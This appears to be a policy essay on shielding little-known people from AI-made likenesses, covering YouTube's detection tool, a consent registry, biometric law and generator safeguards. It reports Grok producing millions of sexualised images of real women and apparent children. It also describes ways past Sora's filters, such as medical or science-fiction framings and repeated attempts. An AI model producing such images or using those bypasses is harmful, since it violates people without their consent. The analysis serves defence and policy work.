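The clearest figures concern sexual images of young people, very few of whom can have been famous. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight knew a victim of fake nudes, and one in 17 said that someone had made fake nudes of them. In February 2026, UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had told researchers that their pictures had been made into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, this was one child in 25.

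Adults became targets on a large scale around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X asked its AI model, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center did not establish how many of the 3 million showed real people who had not consented.

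Non-sexual fakes can also harm lesser-known people. PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* describes a January 2026 case in which scammers promoted their schemes with deepfakes of a personal finance video creator. YouTube was slow to remove the deepfakes. A fake picture of a teacher drunk in a classroom could get the teacher fired, even though it would mean nothing to a stranger.

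### Why an uploaded photograph is enough

The old Stable Diffusion models needed a few hundred training pictures of a person to draw them from their name. The councillor may have a dozen online, so the generator will probably invent a face if a user types only the councillor's name.

An uploaded photograph removes this obstacle, because the face now comes from the request instead of the training data. There are two common ways to use it:

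- **Editing:** The generator keeps the face and redraws something else, such as the clothes or the background. The likeness can be perfect because the software may leave that part of the photograph untouched.
- **Using a reference:** The software converts the photograph into numbers that guide the generator along with the text. The generator can then draw the same face from a new angle or in a new place.

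OpenAI's first Sora model could animate a still image in this way, even if every picture of the councillor had been removed from its training data. The user needs only one clear photograph, which can come from a council website, a school newsletter or a former partner's phone.

When OpenAI released Sora in December 2024, it called uploads of real people "a vector of potential misuse". Its testers had found that users could turn harmless uploads into erotic, violent or deceptive videos, and that the filters needed strengthening.

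### Enrolling with YouTube

One solution is to let anybody join a list. The largest scheme of this kind is YouTube's likeness detection, which searches videos uploaded to the site. It does not control any image generator, so it can find a fake only after someone has made and posted it.

YouTube developed the tool with Creative Artists Agency, the Hollywood agency that later objected to Meta's Muse feature, and widened access in stages.

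| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Members of the YouTube Partner Program, who earn money from their channels |
| March 2026 | A pilot group of government officials, candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Entertainers, with or without a channel |
| May 2026 | All creators aged 18 and over |
| December 2026 | All signed-in users, with or without a channel |

Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026) dates the start of the general rollout to October 21, 2025. YouTube refused to say who was in the March pilot, even when reporters asked about Donald Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. YouTube announced the April expansion in *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026).

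The word "creators" in YouTube's May announcement left some doubt about whether ordinary users could use the tool. A YouTube spokesperson, Jack Malon, said anybody could, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*. Gangwar (2026) removed any remaining doubt on December 9, reporting in *YouTube’s likeness detection is coming to the mobile app* that YouTube no longer required a channel. YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, had announced that the tool now worked in YouTube's phone apps.

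For our councillor, enrolment would work like this:

1. The councillor agrees to let YouTube use biometric technology and submits a government ID and a short selfie video.
2. YouTube checks them, which can take up to five days, and computes a face template from the selfie video and any videos on the councillor's own channel.
3. It scans each new upload once for faces that match the template.
4. The councillor reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video.
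5. YouTube decides whether the video breaks its privacy rules, making allowances for parody and satire.

The ID check keeps out impostors but excludes people without suitable documents. YouTube also does not offer the tool in every country. Its help page sets a minimum age of 18, so pupils apparently cannot enrol, although they are among the most likely victims. A guardian can file a privacy complaint for a child but must first know about the video. A school cannot complain on a teacher's behalf, because YouTube rejects complaints filed for employees.

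The tool also does not search old videos. Someone who enrols after discovering one fake will get no list of the earlier ones. And it searches only YouTube, so it cannot find a fake nude that pupils pass around in a group chat.

### What the numbers show

YouTube has not published how many people have enrolled in its likeness detection tool. MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* reports that 4 million Partner Program members could use it, but eligibility is a poor guide to how many enrolled.

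Removals seem to be rare. In March 2026, YouTube told Axios that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the past year. Amjad Hanif, its vice-president for creator products, said most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". A month later, eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026) reported that YouTube called the number of removals "very small" and had still not published figures on accuracy or false positives.

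These reports came before YouTube opened the tool to everyone. A professional video-maker may welcome a fan's AI-generated clip because it brings publicity, but a teacher gets nothing from one. The low number of removals among creators is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people will have little to remove. The low number might also mean the tool misses many fakes.

YouTube has since made the tool more powerful. From August 2026, a match could lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; nobody altered it with AI; or the person does not appear in it. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that YouTube had not disclosed how many disputes succeed or whether people review all of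 them. Disputes also need to be resolved quickly, because a satirist's video about a minister could be blocked the week before an election.

The developer of an image generator could copy YouTube's enrolment process and check generated pictures against the resulting templates. Google owns YouTube and makes image generators, but it would need to ask enrolled people again before reusing their templates, because YouTube promised in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* to use the setup data only for identity checks and likeness detection. The matching software would also need to be very accurate, because checking pictures against millions of people would produce more false matches, and nobody would review each match the way enrolled people do on YouTube.

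### The Human Consent Registry

The Human Consent Registry lets people declare once what AI companies may do with their identity, and every company is supposed to look up their declaration. RSL Media, a non-profit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, opened the registry on June 23, 2026, at an event in the European Parliament.

According to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), the registry covers a person's name, image, likeness, voice, movement and other personal attributes. Each person can permit use, permit it on certain terms or prohibit it, and the registry translates the choice into a form that software can read. Registration is free, and people can register through their agent if they have one. According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Help Protect Your Likeness*, the registry is open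 to people in the United States and the European Union.

In its announcement, RSL Media told people to "verify their identity" on its website but did not explain what proof it wanted. Proof of identity matters even more here than with an opt-out, because an impostor could also register a former partner and permit every use of that person's likeness.

RSL Media named no image-generation company that had agreed to follow the registry. Its supporters included Creative Artists Agency and Flawless, a company that makes AI tools for film. RSL Media said that AI systems "will be able to" check the registry, but did not say that any of them do. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 supporters of an older standard on which the registry builds, but that standard covers the use of website content, so supporting it does not commit anyone to checking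 faces.

Companies do not have to take part. heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* describes the underlying standard as a technical proposal with no legal force. RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* describes compliance as the likely difficulty, because the system works alongside robots.txt, a file websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away. Some visitors ignore it.

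Even a willing company would have trouble using the registry for uploads. If the councillor has prohibited all use and a neighbour uploads the councillor's photograph without a name, the generator has to recognise the face to find the right entry. RSL Media did not say whether the registry holds photographs or templates for this purpose. If it holds only names and permissions, the company can look up whether the councillor consents but cannot use the registry to identify the councillor in the photograph.

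The registry may be more useful in court. Regulators and rights holders could use its timestamped records of consent as evidence, according to Newman (2026) in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU*. A company with access to a clear prohibition would find it harder to claim that it had assumed consent.

### What biometric law allows

Face matching requires a template of each person, and the law in Europe and Illinois restricts making one, so a company may not be able to list everyone it can find instead of waiting for people to enrol.

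The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies. An ordinary photograph does not count as biometric data, but a template computed from it for identification does. The main exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidance on police use of face recognition that publishing a photograph does not make public the template that software can extract from it. By that reasoning, the exception does not cover a template made from a politician's official portrait. A third exception covers substantial public interest but requires a specific basis in law, which a parliament could provide by passing a law to protect election candidates from fakes.

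The EU's AI Act bans building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet. Collecting three portraits of each member of a parliament is targeted, but downloading every face on the web to protect everybody would probably be illegal.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a policy for deleting the data, at the latest three years after the person's last interaction with the company. YouTube likewise keeps templates for up to three years after a person last signs in. The Act makes no exception for public figures. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a company that listed 10,000 Illinois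 residents without releases could owe between $10 million and $50 million.

A company that wants to list people in these places should therefore ask them first. The Kenyan legislator in the earlier example heard about her entry only after the company had chosen her photographs and approved the entry. A legislator in France or Illinois would have to agree before the company computed a template. Many people would never answer the request, and the least prominent would probably be the hardest to reach. Meta's list of faces has the same limit because it is opt-in in the EU and the UK.

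The law also protects the people in the pictures being checked. To find out whether an uploaded photograph shows a listed person, the software has to compute a template for whoever is in it. The European Data Protection Board considered a similar case in its *Guidelines 3/2019*, in which a hotel uses cameras to recognise VIPs who have consented, and so scans every other guest as well. The Board concluded that the system would be unlawful unless all the other guests had also consented.

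YouTube scans the faces of people who have not enrolled, including children, and discards the data immediately. It relies on its "legitimate interests" to do this, but those are not among the GDPR's exceptions for biometric identification. It appears to argue that the tool cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled. That argument succeeded in the United States in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), where a man without a Facebook account sued under the Illinois law because Facebook had scanned his face in friends' photographs. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the resulting data could not identify him. The hotel example suggests that European regulators might be less likely to accept this argument.

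This problem is smaller for pictures made from text alone, because an invented face belongs to nobody. A company could also keep a list of the names of people who have not agreed to a template and check prompts against that list. The names would still be personal data under European law, but not biometric data.

### Safeguards that need no list

A company can protect the councillor without knowing who the councillor is. It can restrict what users do to any real person, or help after a fake appears.

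| Safeguard | Where it works best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting uploads of real people | Fakes of people the model has never seen | Users who lie about consent; other companies' generators |
| Blocking sexual or degrading edits of anyone | Fake nudes | Scenes that are harmful only to someone who knows the person |
| Removing private names from prompts | Likenesses learned in training; false captions | Uploaded photographs |
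| Fast removal after a complaint | Public posts that the victim knows about | Private messages, saved copies and fakes nobody has reported |

Limiting uploads most directly addresses what makes obscure people vulnerable. When OpenAI launched the first Sora, it let only some users upload pictures of people, monitored them closely and banned uploads showing minors. To enforce that ban, it built a classifier that estimates whether someone is under 18. In a test, the classifier correctly flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults. OpenAI acknowledged that such software can underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, so adults in those groups may have photographs of themselves rejected more often.

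Under a strict limit, a user cannot put their grandmother in a birthday card. OpenAI later relaxed its limit for Sora by accepting a user's statement that everyone shown had agreed, which does little to stop a vengeful former partner. As a middle course, a company could accept only photographs of the user and compare each upload with a selfie taken in the app. This takes one comparison instead of thousands, and the company needs to keep only the template of a user who has agreed. Friends and relatives could use their own phones to approve pictures that include them.

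Blocking sexual edits of any real person is the best protection against the worst harm. The filter only needs to detect that the picture shows a real person and that the request would sexualise them, so it can protect a pupil as well as a film star. In January 2026, X announced that it would stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. That rule needs no list, and it would have prevented many of the pictures made in the preceding weeks.

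Filters of this kind still let some requests through. In OpenAI's test of Sora on nudity and suggestive content, which used about 200 forbidden samples in each category, the safeguards stopped 97.59%. If each attempt independently had a 2.41% chance of passing, a user who made 30 attempts would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9759³⁰ ≈ 0.52). Testers also found that medical or science-fiction settings weakened the filters until OpenAI added further safeguards. The company should therefore suspend users who keep trying, instead of treating each request separately.

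Degrading edits are harder to define than sexual ones. Most filters could learn to block a picture of someone in a dog collar, but they would probably miss a picture of a Muslim woman with her headscarf removed, a recovering alcoholic in a bar, or the councillor accepting an envelope from a local builder. Each looks harmless to someone who does not know the person. A company could block more of these by refusing all realistic edits that place a real person in a new scene, but this would also stop people from making holiday pictures of themselves.

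Removing private names from prompts helps less. OpenAI rewrote Sora prompts partly to reduce the risk that a private individual's name would produce that person's likeness, but the model could not have drawn most of these people anyway. The safeguard matters more for someone who has a few hundred pictures online but is too obscure for the protected list. It can also prevent false captions. If a picture shows an invented man in handcuffs and a news banner with a councillor's name, people who have never met the councillor may believe the man is him. A face matcher would miss this fake because the face doesn't match any real person's.

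When prevention fails, the victim needs the image removed quickly. Since May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover non-intimate fakes, such as the one of the councillor and the envelope, but other laws may. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 post by the law firm Wiley, describes a growing number of state laws against AI replicas of real people. The older right of publicity mainly covers commercial use of someone's identity, so it is more useful to an actor shown in a fake advertisement than to a teacher shown in a fake scandal.

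A picture can spread through a school in forty-eight hours, and removing a post does not remove the copies on pupils' phones. Unlike the platform, the company that made the generator can trace the picture to the account that created it. OpenAI built an internal search tool to help its investigators judge whether a video came from Sora. With a similar tool for images, a company could respond to a complaint by suspending the user and deleting any other fakes of the same person from the account.

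The company could also block the source photograph from being uploaded again. Software can compute a digital fingerprint of the whole picture that still matches after someone resizes or compresses it. Because the fingerprint describes the photograph rather than the face, it does not require a face template. OpenAI already compared Sora uploads with a database of known child abuse images. A fingerprint would not catch a different photograph of the same person, so the company should also offer the victim a place on the protected list and make a template only if the victim agrees.
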